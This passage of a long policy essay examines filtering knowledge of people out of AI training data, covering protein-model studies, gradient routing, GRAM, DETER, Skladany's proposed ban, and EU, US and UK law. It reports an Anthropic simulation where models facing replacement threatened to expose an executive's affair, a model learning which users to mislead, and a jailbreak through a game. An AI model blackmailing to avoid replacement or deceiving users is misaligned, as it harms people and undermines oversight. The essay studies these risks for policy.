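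The laboratory could clear the system's memory before every task, or give it test results without the engineers' comments. Either measure would make the system less useful, because it would repeat mistakes that someone had already corrected.

The problem would grow if future models kept adjusting their weights while in use. In *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, one participant argues that removing virology would still help, because a model would need to take in millions of tokens to make up for the loss. This is less reassuring for knowledge of people, because a model designing turbine blades deals with people all day but is unlikely to come across millions of tokens of virology.

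### Removing viruses from protein models

The evidence on further training is much better. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an October 2026 study, used the design of Meta's ESM-2. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 50 million protein sequences. Protein models contain no knowledge about people, so the results bear on persuasion only by analogy. But because protein databases label sequences by organism, the researchers could test a filter that made few mistakes.

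The researchers defined six sets of proteins, each lying entirely inside the one before it.

| Set | Contents | Share of sequences removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect organisms with complex cells | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect people | 0.11% |
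| 4 | Proteins from human viruses on biosecurity control lists | No model trained |
| 5 | Proteins from influenza A | No model trained |

They trained filtered models for sets 0 to 3, but only for sets 0 and 1 at 3 billion parameters. They used the two narrowest sets to sort the test proteins. They tested each model on three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, ranking mutations by their effect on a protein, and predicting which distant parts of a chain touch when it folds. The next table shows how removing all viral proteins (set 1) changed the largest model's results.

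| Test | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in amino acids | Clearly worse | Practically unchanged |
| Ranking mutations (correlation with laboratory results) | 0.124 lower | Practically unchanged |
| Predicting contacts | 2.8 percentage points lower | 0.6 points higher |

Filtering made every model worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins, but it clearly hurt the ranking of viral mutations only in the two largest. It also prevented most of the improvement in ranking these mutations that came with size. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones improved by 0.196 and the filtered ones by 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

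The results behind these averages differed greatly between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's decline in filling in amino acids. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the model's ranking of mutations had got worse. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses and fairly poor at many other families, so the filter had less ability to remove in those families. A filter against knowledge of people could likewise lower a model's average score on social understanding while hardly affecting the one skill that matters for misleading an engineer.

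The researchers also compared broad and narrow filters in models with 650 million parameters. Set 0 contains 42 times as many sequences as set 3, but removing it damaged viral predictions only about 1.6 times as much. Narrow filters mostly affected predictions for the virus families they removed. The models evidently needed examples from a family to predict it well, and learned little about it from other viruses. This supports the idea that filtering works on precise knowledge.

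### Restoring the missing knowledge for under $80

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing viral sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows how much computing this took for filling in amino acids, which required more than the other ability they tried to restore. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The dollar figures are based on the study's assumption that an H100, a specialised AI chip, costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its top speed.

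| Parameters | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Less than 0.04 | Less than $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Even the largest models needed less than half a percent as many tokens as in their original training. Retraining made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but they regained far more than they lost. The token count doesn't include the work of finding and preparing the data, an omission the researchers consider reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are public. The same reasoning could apply to text about people, most of which is also public.

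In a further experiment, the researchers trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on data that the filter allowed, namely laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and the laboratory results for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But an unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the gap between the two narrowed by only about a fifth, from about 0.116. Most of the improvement apparently came from general skill at judging mutations, which also works on viruses.

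A laboratory could accidentally cause this kind of return. Training a science-only system to write clearer explanations might make it more persuasive without teaching it anything new about people. The system would still be less persuasive than an unfiltered one with the same training, but more persuasive than when the laboratory first approved it. Whether the filter has failed depends on which comparison is used as the standard.

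### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Studies of protein and language models have both found that filtering does more damage, relative to an unfiltered model, as models grow. Their results differ on how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training to regain medical knowledge, whereas the protein study found that larger models needed a larger share. The protein researchers had expected larger models to need a smaller share. Their larger models improved faster with each step but started further behind.

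Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies calculate the share. All the protein models trained on about 315 billion tokens, whatever their size, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text. If a model ten times larger needs twice as many tokens to recover, its share is double the smaller model's when both originally trained on the same amount of text, but only a fifth of the smaller model's when the larger one trained on ten times as much.

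This can't be the whole explanation, though. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical experiment with language models of four sizes and reported the number of tokens directly. After document filtering, a model with 113 million parameters needed about 130,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers, and one with 1.03 billion parameters needed about 100,000. In language, even the absolute number of tokens needed did not grow with model size. The protein and language results may differ because the material is so different, or because of how long each model trained. Neither result can safely be extrapolated to a system hundreds of times larger.

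### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Developers of biological models have already used this kind of filtering in public releases. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the developers left out certain viruses and also made sure the model would not give productive answers about them. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, notes that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and at related predictions.

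ESM3-open was trained without viral proteins or any sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. Its developers also removed its ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. The filtering made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but did little harm to its performance elsewhere.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether further training could undo the effect of excluding certain genomes from Evo 2's training data. They trained the version with 7 billion parameters on genomes of the excluded kind, then tested how well it could identify mutations that help a virus evade immunity. The virus was in neither set of training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than guessing, the retrained one scored 0.59, and a tool built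 for the task scored 0.8.

This is a much weaker recovery than in the protein study, but the two results are hard to compare. There is no unfiltered Evo 2, so the result shows that some ability returns but not how much the filter had removed. Black and colleagues also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could take in at once, which may have reduced its performance, and they didn't test whether it could design anything.

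### Confining a subject to part of the network

Some researchers try to control where a network stores knowledge of a subject so that they can delete it later. Normally, every training text can adjust weights throughout the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a method in *Gradient Routing* that blocks some of these adjustments depending on the text. If text about viruses can change only a small reserved part of the network, most of what the model learns about viruses should end up there. The developer then sets the weights in that part to zero.

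Labels are never complete, so removing all the labelled text would still leave some text on the subject. Routing seems to catch related text even when nobody labelled it. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the network's internal activity. That position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, an effect they call absorption. Once part of a network has become useful for a subject, the model uses it for similar text too, so there is less pressure during training to learn the same thing elsewhere.

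"Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" tests a method that confines what a model learns about a subject to a reserved part of the model, which is then deleted. The researchers first used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed the subject better than filtering did. But the model also became worse at the other stories, and more so as they routed more text. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed just 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved part badly damaged everything the model knew, so they had to retrain it briefly on general text. After that and a little retraining on biology, the model was still noticeably worse at virology and only slightly worse at other text.

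Cloud and colleagues suggest that a reserved part could also serve as a warning, because strong activity there would show that the model is using the subject. Garrabrant wanted such a signal for thoughts about people. A developer could train a model with a part reserved for knowledge about people and monitor that part instead of deleting it, although the signal would miss any social knowledge stored elsewhere.

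### SGTM and incomplete labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called SGTM, short for selective gradient masking. It treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as belonging to the forget domain changes only the reserved weights.
- While the model trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
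- Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

To measure what escapes, the researchers trained a small model on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They define

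leakage = equivalent tokens / unlabelled tokens = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage under SGTM fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

This could help with the social knowledge that any filter misses. At the same rate, a model would learn about as much from 2,000 novels' worth of missed text as it normally would from 13 novels. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because Spanish is easy to tell apart from English, while writers discuss people in the same words they use for everything else. Developers would also have to put labelled text about people into the training set, so the model would have that knowledge until they deleted it.

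In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed articles classed as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They counted how many biology tokens each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
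|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM resisted relearning for as long as the strict filter did and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences, but it needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The Wikipedia training set contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Relearning the removed biology took about two thirds as much biology text, which is a large share of the original but a small amount by today's standards. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, someone could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

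### One model with several levels of access

A network with a removable part is two models, a full one before deletion and a restricted one afterwards. Roland and colleagues extended this to several subjects with a method called GRAM. They add a small module to the network for each restricted subject and train it mainly on that subject's text. The operator can then switch each module on or off. A hospital laboratory, for example, might get the virology module but not the cybersecurity one. Four modules allow 16 combinations, each of which would need a separate training run with data filtering.

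Their main test used models with 800 million parameters, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. To measure the result, they ask how far an ordinary model had got in its training when it reached the same level:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach that level / its whole training run.

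A ratio of 1 means the model is as good at the subject as a fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is as good as an ordinary model halfway through training. With a subject's module turned off, GRAM performed almost as if it had been trained without that subject's text, and its general ability hardly declined. When only half the text had labels, GRAM reduced the average ratio for removed subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

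Roland and colleagues also compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects, whether they used filtering or GRAM. They suspect that a small model's skill at virology text is mostly general skill with language, which filtering doesn't remove, and that more of a large model's skill comes from knowledge of virology.

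However, Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than smaller ones. If a certain level of skill is dangerous, a large enough restricted model might reach it even if it is far behind its unrestricted counterpart.

The larger models also recovered less when the researchers trained them on the removed subject, but this test used about half a million tokens at every size. That is a smaller fraction of a larger model's original training, so the trend is weak evidence about an attacker who trains on more tokens. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in its products.

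The researchers also tested a simpler approach than GRAM. They trained a model on filtered text, then used the LoRA method to train a separate small add-on for each restricted subject. This worked about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete, but not when half were missing. Switching on several add-ons at once also made the model worse.

With either approach, a laboratory could give a science-only system knowledge of people for a job that needs it, such as forecasting how passengers will use a new railway line, and remove it for other jobs. A developer would have to delete the module before releasing the model's weights openly. If a closed laboratory kept the module on its premises, the restriction would be only as reliable as the control over who can switch the module on.

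### Training a model against a subject

Filtering a subject out of the training data keeps a model from learning it, but doesn't make the subject harder to learn later. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, tries to do both. They removed the most medical text, which made up a fifth of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent, the simple unlearning method that makes predictions worse, on the most medical part of the removed text.

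The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 times |
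| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 times |

The advantage grew quickly with model size, although the researchers used somewhat gentler settings for the largest model. But every model in the experiment eventually caught up, and even a 20-fold increase left the amount of text needed small. Two million tokens are about as much text as 17 novels, or 0.01% of the model's original training data. By the protein study's conversion, the computing would take less than a minute on one chip and cost a few cents.

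Predicting medical papers is also a fairly lenient test of recovery, because a model can improve at it by learning how such papers are written. At the end of a much longer attack, the large DETER model still scored lower on medical questions than the model with document filtering, but by then it was no better protected than the model with token filtering.

DETER did little harm to general ability. It reduced biology knowledge more, since biology overlaps with medicine, but at the largest model size it did less damage there than token filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi also tried starting the suppression later in training, which made the knowledge harder to restore but did more damage to biology at 521 million parameters.

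Testing a model without further training can make a suppression method look more effective than it is. Training algorithms keep a running record of recent adjustments, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for learning and for suppression. When they used a shared record, the model looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra ignorance disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. The shared record also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

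Labelling mistakes do more harm under DETER than under filtering. If a filter wrongly removes a useful document, the model only fails to learn from it, but DETER may also train the model against it. The researchers could limit this problem in medicine by choosing only the most clearly medical documents. A developer who wanted to suppress knowledge of people could similarly choose sales manuals and interrogation guides. Using novels or forum discussions would be riskier, because it would also train the model against the ordinary language it needs to understand a request.

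## Rules on what a model may be trained on

Moonshot chose to remove security material from its model's later training, and its competitors did not have to do the same. A law could require developers to leave certain subjects out of their training data. This would be unusual, because most AI laws deal with what a system does or what its developer must publish.

### A ban on behavioural economics and neuroscience

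Martin Skladany, in *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, proposes a law of this kind for knowledge about people. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, calls the restrictions "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that limit a model's output. Lawmakers would forbid developers to train AI models on research in two fields:

- **Behavioural economics**, the study of how people's decisions depart from the ones a perfectly rational person would make. Skladany's list includes framing effects, herd behaviour, loss aversion, choice overload, present bias, the endowment effect, social normalisation and anchoring. Loss aversion, for example, means that people mind losing £10 more than they enjoy gaining £10.
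- **Neuroscience**, from how regions of the brain interact to how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions.

Lawmakers would add to the list as research advances. Skladany suggests research on child development as a relatively uncontroversial addition, to stop companies from using it to manipulate children. He would allow exceptions for limited systems used in medical and public health research. Specialised educational tools could also be exempt if a firewall separated them from other AI programs, the internet and other training data. An international treaty would follow.

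Skladany argues that guardrails can't work alone because developers would have to anticipate every trick. He cites a hacker who invited ChatGPT to play a game and so got it to explain how to make a bomb. If the instructions had never been in the training data, the trick would probably have failed. He also thinks it is simpler to check the training data beforehand, because subtle manipulation is hard to spot in a model's output.

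Filtering works best on precise knowledge, such as bomb-making instructions. Manipulation often requires nothing so specific, as Skladany's own opening example illustrates. In a simulation by Anthropic, AI models with access to an executive's emails discovered that they were about to be replaced and that the executive was having an affair. Many of them threatened to reveal the affair. They learned the secret from the emails, and a model can learn from almost any novel that people fear exposure.

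Skladany also worries about social media feeds and chatbots that keep people coming back. But these systems can learn how to do this from clicks and ratings. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a small model learned from its reward alone which users it could safely mislead.

### What the ban would cover

Suppose a law barred developers from training general-purpose AI models on research in behavioural economics or neuroscience. A court would have to decide what counts as research. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on their theory of how people weigh gains and losses clearly does. An encyclopedia article summarising the paper probably doesn't, though a model could learn the same idea from it. A sales manual that recommends telling customers that stock is running low probably doesn't either. A ban on research alone would therefore miss the practical handbooks that a filter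 could most easily find, while a ban on any text that conveys the ideas would cover a large share of ordinary writing.

Skladany's ban could remove too much neuroscience. The field includes work on anaesthetics, epilepsy and eyesight that would be very useful to a scientific system but of little use to a manipulator. The ban would take some science out of a general model and leave in novels, political speeches and forum arguments, whereas STEM AI would do roughly the opposite.

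Skladany wants policymakers to draw up the list and says that society should decide what chatbots are trained on. If parliament had to approve every change, the list would soon be out of date. A regulator could act faster, but officials would then decide what AI models may learn, and advertisers and technology companies would lobby them. Whoever wrote the list would also need a way to settle doubtful cases.

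### Models already trained

Skladany expects companies to object that they can't make existing models forget what they have learned. He calls this a smokescreen because retraining is expensive but possible. He is right that a company could train a new model from scratch. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from an existing model, is much cheaper but less reliable.

A ban that applied only to new training data would leave a large loophole, because companies often make a new product by training an old model further, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro. The law would have to cover every earlier version that a product was built on, and any other model that wrote its training text or rated its answers. It could do nothing about copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

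Skladany compares the task with content moderation. Social media companies have to check uploads from hundreds of millions of people, while an AI company only has to clean a collection it put together itself. The biology experiment supports him on the amount of work involved, since its filter needed little computing power. The main difficulty is deciding what to remove. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an article on pensions teaches manipulation, whereas moderators can usually recognise a terrorist video.

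### Useful psychology

The ban might make a general model less useful on subjects such as pensions. Present bias, the tendency to favour rewards now over larger ones later, is one reason people save too little for old age. Governments have responded with schemes that enrol workers automatically. A general model trained under the ban would be worse at helping an official design such a scheme or a critic explain what is wrong with it. It would also be worse at explaining to a shopper why "only two left at this price" is tempting.

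Skladany's exceptions for medicine and education don't cover consumer advice, economic policy or law. They might not cover much of medicine in practice, because someone worried about their gambling may well ask an ordinary chatbot instead of a specialised medical system.

The model would still learn about gambling and special offers from other text, so both the loss and the protection would be only partial.

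Skladany admits that an AI might work out human weaknesses from the way people communicate, and that some companies or governments would break the law, but he argues that neither is a reason to do nothing. That is a good argument if the ban has few drawbacks. Judging by the persuasion experiments, though, the ban would do little to stop AI from changing people's opinions and might do more to stop it from getting them to act.

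### Hacking as a test case

An earlier essay, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, suggests starting with subjects that are easier to define. Its author, who has a background in cybersecurity, would leave out known software flaws, techniques for exploiting them and hacking tools, along with knowledge that helps people make biological weapons. The essay presents this as a good first test of regulating training data, for several reasons:

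- The material is narrow and has distinctive vocabulary, so a small classifier could find it.
- Most users don't need it, so developers have little reason to insist on keeping it.
- Developers have reasons of their own to remove it, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity.
- Security testers and armed forces who do need it could train narrow models.

Safety-minded companies would filter their training data first, others would follow as shared tools made filtering cheap, and lawmakers could then require it. The author doesn't claim that this would solve AI alignment or do much about superintelligence.

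One reader objected that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code, and that users in a hurry would ignore any warning. The author replied that the training data could still cover common mistakes and how to avoid them, which is mainly what programmers need to know. They rarely need to know how attackers exploit a particular flaw or get round an operating system's protections. This reply persuaded a reader.

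Moonshot's experience partly supports the essay, since the company removed the material voluntarily and its model remained competitive at coding. But the model could still exploit most of the flaws in the company's test, whereas the essay had placed models that can work out attacks for themselves further in the future.

Even if a ban on hacking material worked well, that would be weak evidence that a ban on knowledge of people would work. Almost all writing contains such knowledge, and developers have strong commercial reasons to keep it, because customers want assistants that understand them.

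### What current laws require

An AI law can forbid certain uses or effects of a system (a conduct rule), require its developer to publish or report something (a disclosure rule), or limit what the developer may use for training (a content rule). The table applies these categories to the main European and American rules.

| Rule | Type | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Conduct | Bans AI systems that use certain manipulative practices |
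| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Disclosure | Developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary risk management | Companies that sign assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models |
| California AB 2013 | Disclosure | Developers of generative AI describe their training data online |
| California SB 53 | Mainly disclosure | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
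| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly disclosure | Similar to SB 53, but with 72 hours to report |

None of these rules bars a subject from training.

Article 5 of the AI Act comes closest to addressing Skladany's concern. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation in a harmful way.

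Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that a jacket is the last one in stock. This is deceptive, but buying an unnecessary jacket is probably not a significant harm, so Article 5 may not apply. Older EU consumer law forbids traders from rushing customers into a decision by falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time. Neither rule prohibits the model from knowing about the technique.

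Skladany considers the AI Act too weak because it tolerates practices such as compulsion loops, which keep people playing or scrolling for the next small reward, as long as they cause no significant harm. He also doubts that anyone will detect the most skilful manipulation. This is a weakness of conduct rules, since victims who don't notice manipulation won't complain about it. It is also a problem for a content rule, because nobody could easily tell whether the rule had reduced manipulation.

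The EU's public summary wouldn't reveal much about a model's knowledge of psychology. In the official template, developers list the main collections of data and the most heavily used websites, and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. Research on loss aversion is legal, so a developer wouldn't have to mention whether it was included. Under California's AB 2013, developers must disclose the sources and types of data, and whether they cleaned or changed the data and why. A developer that filtered out psychology might have to say so in general terms, but keeping it would be legal.

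Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, companies that sign it must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code lists filtering the training data as one example of a safety measure. A company could remove manuals on manipulation from its training data as part of its commitments under the code, but it could instead monitor outputs or train the model to refuse.

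SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, which are events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Extortion by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight can count, but only if it causes harm on that scale, so the blackmail in Anthropic's simulation would not have qualified even if it had been real. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

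### Content rules that already exist

Some laws restrict training content without banning a subject. Child sexual abuse images are illegal to possess in most countries, so a developer can't lawfully collect them there. Copyright and privacy laws can rule out particular books or personal records, but a developer may still use other texts on the same topic. Skladany also mentions a Colorado law that requires consent before a company uses data from a person's nervous system, but doesn't restrict published neuroscience.

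China goes further with a 2024 technical standard, under which developers should not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, including content that promotes overthrowing the socialist system. This rule is much closer to what Skladany has in mind than anything in the table, though its aim is different.

Researchers have mostly proposed filtering training data for narrower purposes than restricting a model to one domain. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends research on shared filters for child abuse material and for text that could help people make weapons. To protect users' mental health, it recommends measuring flattery, running careful trials before wide release and monitoring for vulnerable users. Its priorities for protecting users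 don't include removing psychology from training data.

### Task-specific models in public services

At a British parliamentary hearing with the government's AI Security Institute in October 2026, Sarah Edwards, the Labour MP for Tamworth, said it wasn't clear to her why developers need to train models on everything in the world. She suggested that models for specific tasks would be much easier to contain if the government wanted to use them in the public sector.

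Edwards is a member of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and probably said this on 13 October, when the committee heard from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and two senior civil servants for its inquiry *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

Her suggestion is most practical where the task has little to do with people. A hospital could use a model trained only on medical scans, and a water company could use one trained on measurements from its pipes. But many public services consist of dealing with people. A system that helps someone apply for benefits has to understand a confused description of their circumstances, so it may need more knowledge of people than a physics assistant. Limiting a model to one task therefore doesn't necessarily keep it ignorant of people.

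Giving a model one task also doesn't require training it on one subject. A council could take a general model and allow it only to sort planning applications. That would restrict what the model does as long as the limits worked, but the model would keep everything it learned in training. Edwards's suggestion applies to the training itself, which would give stronger protection if someone got round the limits.

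The UK government prefers to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", as the minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer of April 2026 (reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and are less able to spot the risks. A rule on training data would place the duty on the developer.

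Britain has no such rule. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) found that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The report lists ten gaps, including insufficient controls on training and insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases. It suggests several remedies, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Under such a duty, a developer might choose to filter its data, but would not have to follow a list of forbidden subjects.

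### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann warn that censors can also use methods for making AI safer. A filter that removes instructions for making weapons can also remove an account of a massacre. They consider keyword filters well suited to erasing particular facts, while filters based on language models can remove broader ideas or viewpoints. Since a model can't repeat what it never learned, its users may not realise that anything is missing.

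The Chinese government does more than tell companies what to delete. Ball and Hackemann report that in 2023 it blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text. Censorship also affects foreign models. Much of the available text in simplified Chinese comes from a censored internet, so some Western models give censored answers in that language even though their developers didn't intend it.

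Skladany cites Chinese censorship as evidence that his plan is feasible. He argues that if governments can remove discussion of the Tiananmen Square massacre to control their citizens, others can remove data to protect theirs. The example shows that large-scale filtering is possible, but by using it he concedes the objection's main point, that the same tools serve both purposes. Besides, China's internet censorship is designed to stop people from reading things, which is a different problem from stopping a model from inferring them.

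A government could extend his list for political reasons. The list already includes herd behaviour, and a government might decide that this covers research on how protests spread. It could then easily go on to remove accounts of the protests themselves.

A democratic country could reduce this danger by publishing the list, requiring a parliamentary vote on every addition and letting courts remove items. People could still read the research themselves, which they can't do under ordinary censorship. That difference matters less as more people rely on AI to find information. In the United States, companies would probably challenge the list as a violation of free speech.

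Ball and Hackemann don't want to stop safety research. Their remedies include competition between a variety of models, better audits and public education. A ban that applied to every developer would work against competition between models, because every model would have the same gaps and users couldn't discover them by comparing answers.

### Whom filters remove

Even a well-meant filter can remove text about some groups of people more often than text about others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on language models and tests seven filters on samples of web pages. It measures how often each filter removed text that mentioned real people by name. The table gives the percentage removed by four of the filters. "Post-colonial" refers to people from formerly colonised countries and to minorities such as African Americans.

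| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to selected web pages | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word list removed nearly twice as much text about Western women as about Western men. One likely reason is that such lists contain sexual terms and insults, which often appear in text about women, including text that condemns abuse.

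Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering makes vulnerable groups less visible, but their figures show that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the filter. Women accounted for about 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The word list would reduce this to about 21.2%, while the last filter in the table would raise it to nearly 25%, because it removes much more text about men than about women.

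Nobody seems to have run this test on a filter that removes knowledge of people. Such a filter might well remove accounts by people who have been manipulated, such as victims of domestic abuse or older people who lost their savings to a fraudster. The model would then know less about the people the law is meant to protect. A regulator could require developers to measure which groups a filter affects and to restore wrongly deleted text, but if the whole subject were banned, little of the deleted text would qualify.

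### Competition between developers

A company that obeys a ban may lose customers to one that doesn't, and how many it loses depends on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues removed dual-use biology from a model's training data with almost no loss of general ability, so a company could probably do the same without losing many customers. Knowledge of people is far more valuable commercially, because it makes a model better at customer service, teaching, writing and sales.

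Skladany thinks a large country could set the standard alone. If the United States introduced datarails, foreign companies would probably comply to keep access to its market. He thinks such a law is unlikely under President Trump, who wants to speed up AI development. As precedents for a treaty, he points to international limits on gene editing and nuclear weapons, which he says have worked reasonably well.

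A government can use market access to stop a company from selling a service, but this gives it less power over open-weight models, which people can download from abroad and run on their own computers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most leading models come from the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models. A ban on text would also be harder to enforce than nuclear controls, because anyone can copy a psychology paper, while enriching uranium takes large and unusual facilities.

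These problems would matter less for a science-only system, whose customers want alloys and proofs rather than good conversation. The ban puts developers at a competitive disadvantage mainly when it applies to general assistants.

### Alternatives to a ban

Suppose a company wants to sell a system that designs alloys and a coach that helps people negotiate pay rises. Skladany's ban would make the coach harder to build, unless it counted as an educational tool. The ban would have little effect on the alloy system, which could still use its engineers' ratings to learn which reports they accept.

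Under a licensing scheme, the company would need a licence for the coach, with conditions such as telling users that it is an AI and never letting it negotiate for a seller. The alloy system could be exempt if the company had kept data about people out of its training. This would give companies a reason to build restricted systems without forbidding general ones. But a licensing authority would need the expertise to judge applications, and large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Someone would also have to check what the alloy system had learned, which *How compliance could be checked* discusses.

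Procurement rules could restrict training data without a new list of forbidden subjects. A public laboratory could use its contract to bar the supplier from training the alloy system on ratings from its staff or on their emails. This is probably the easiest way to act on Edwards's suggestion, and it would create a market for restricted systems before any law required them. Britain already sets some technical conditions for AI. Another written answer on Parallel Parliament, from June 2026, describes a new international standard for the security of AI systems, which the government helped to create. The standard sets baseline security requirements, so a contract would have to add any limits on subject matter. Procurement rules also wouldn't cover products that the government doesn't buy.

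Tiered access means only approved users can use the most sensitive data or abilities. A developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users the full one, as Rathi and Radford propose for medicine. An owner of sensitive data could keep it on a secure system where approved researchers can analyse but not copy it, as some health services do with patient records. It is too late to do this with published psychology, which is already in libraries and on the web.

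Tiered access could still work for data that companies haven't published. A social media company may have records of which messages made millions of people click, buy or stay online, and an AI company has records of which answers users liked. These could teach a model more about influencing particular people than a textbook on loss aversion would. Lawmakers could restrict the sale of such records, or forbid companies to reward a model for changing users' opinions or keeping them online. Such a rule would target training that teaches manipulation directly and leave published research available. But ordinary ratings also reward flattery, so lawmakers would have to say when training a model to please its users becomes training it to manipulate them.

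## How compliance could be checked

Suppose a company claims an exemption for its alloy system because it trained the system without data about people. An inspector would have to establish three things:

1. The data that the company declares contain little or nothing on the banned subject.
2. The company trained the model on those data and on nothing else.
3. The finished model lacks the ability that lawmakers wanted to withhold.

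An inspector needs to check the training data, confirm that the company didn't train the model on anything else, and test the model itself. The test is needed because a capable model may have worked out the banned subject even if it learned only from clean data.

### Reading a sample of the data
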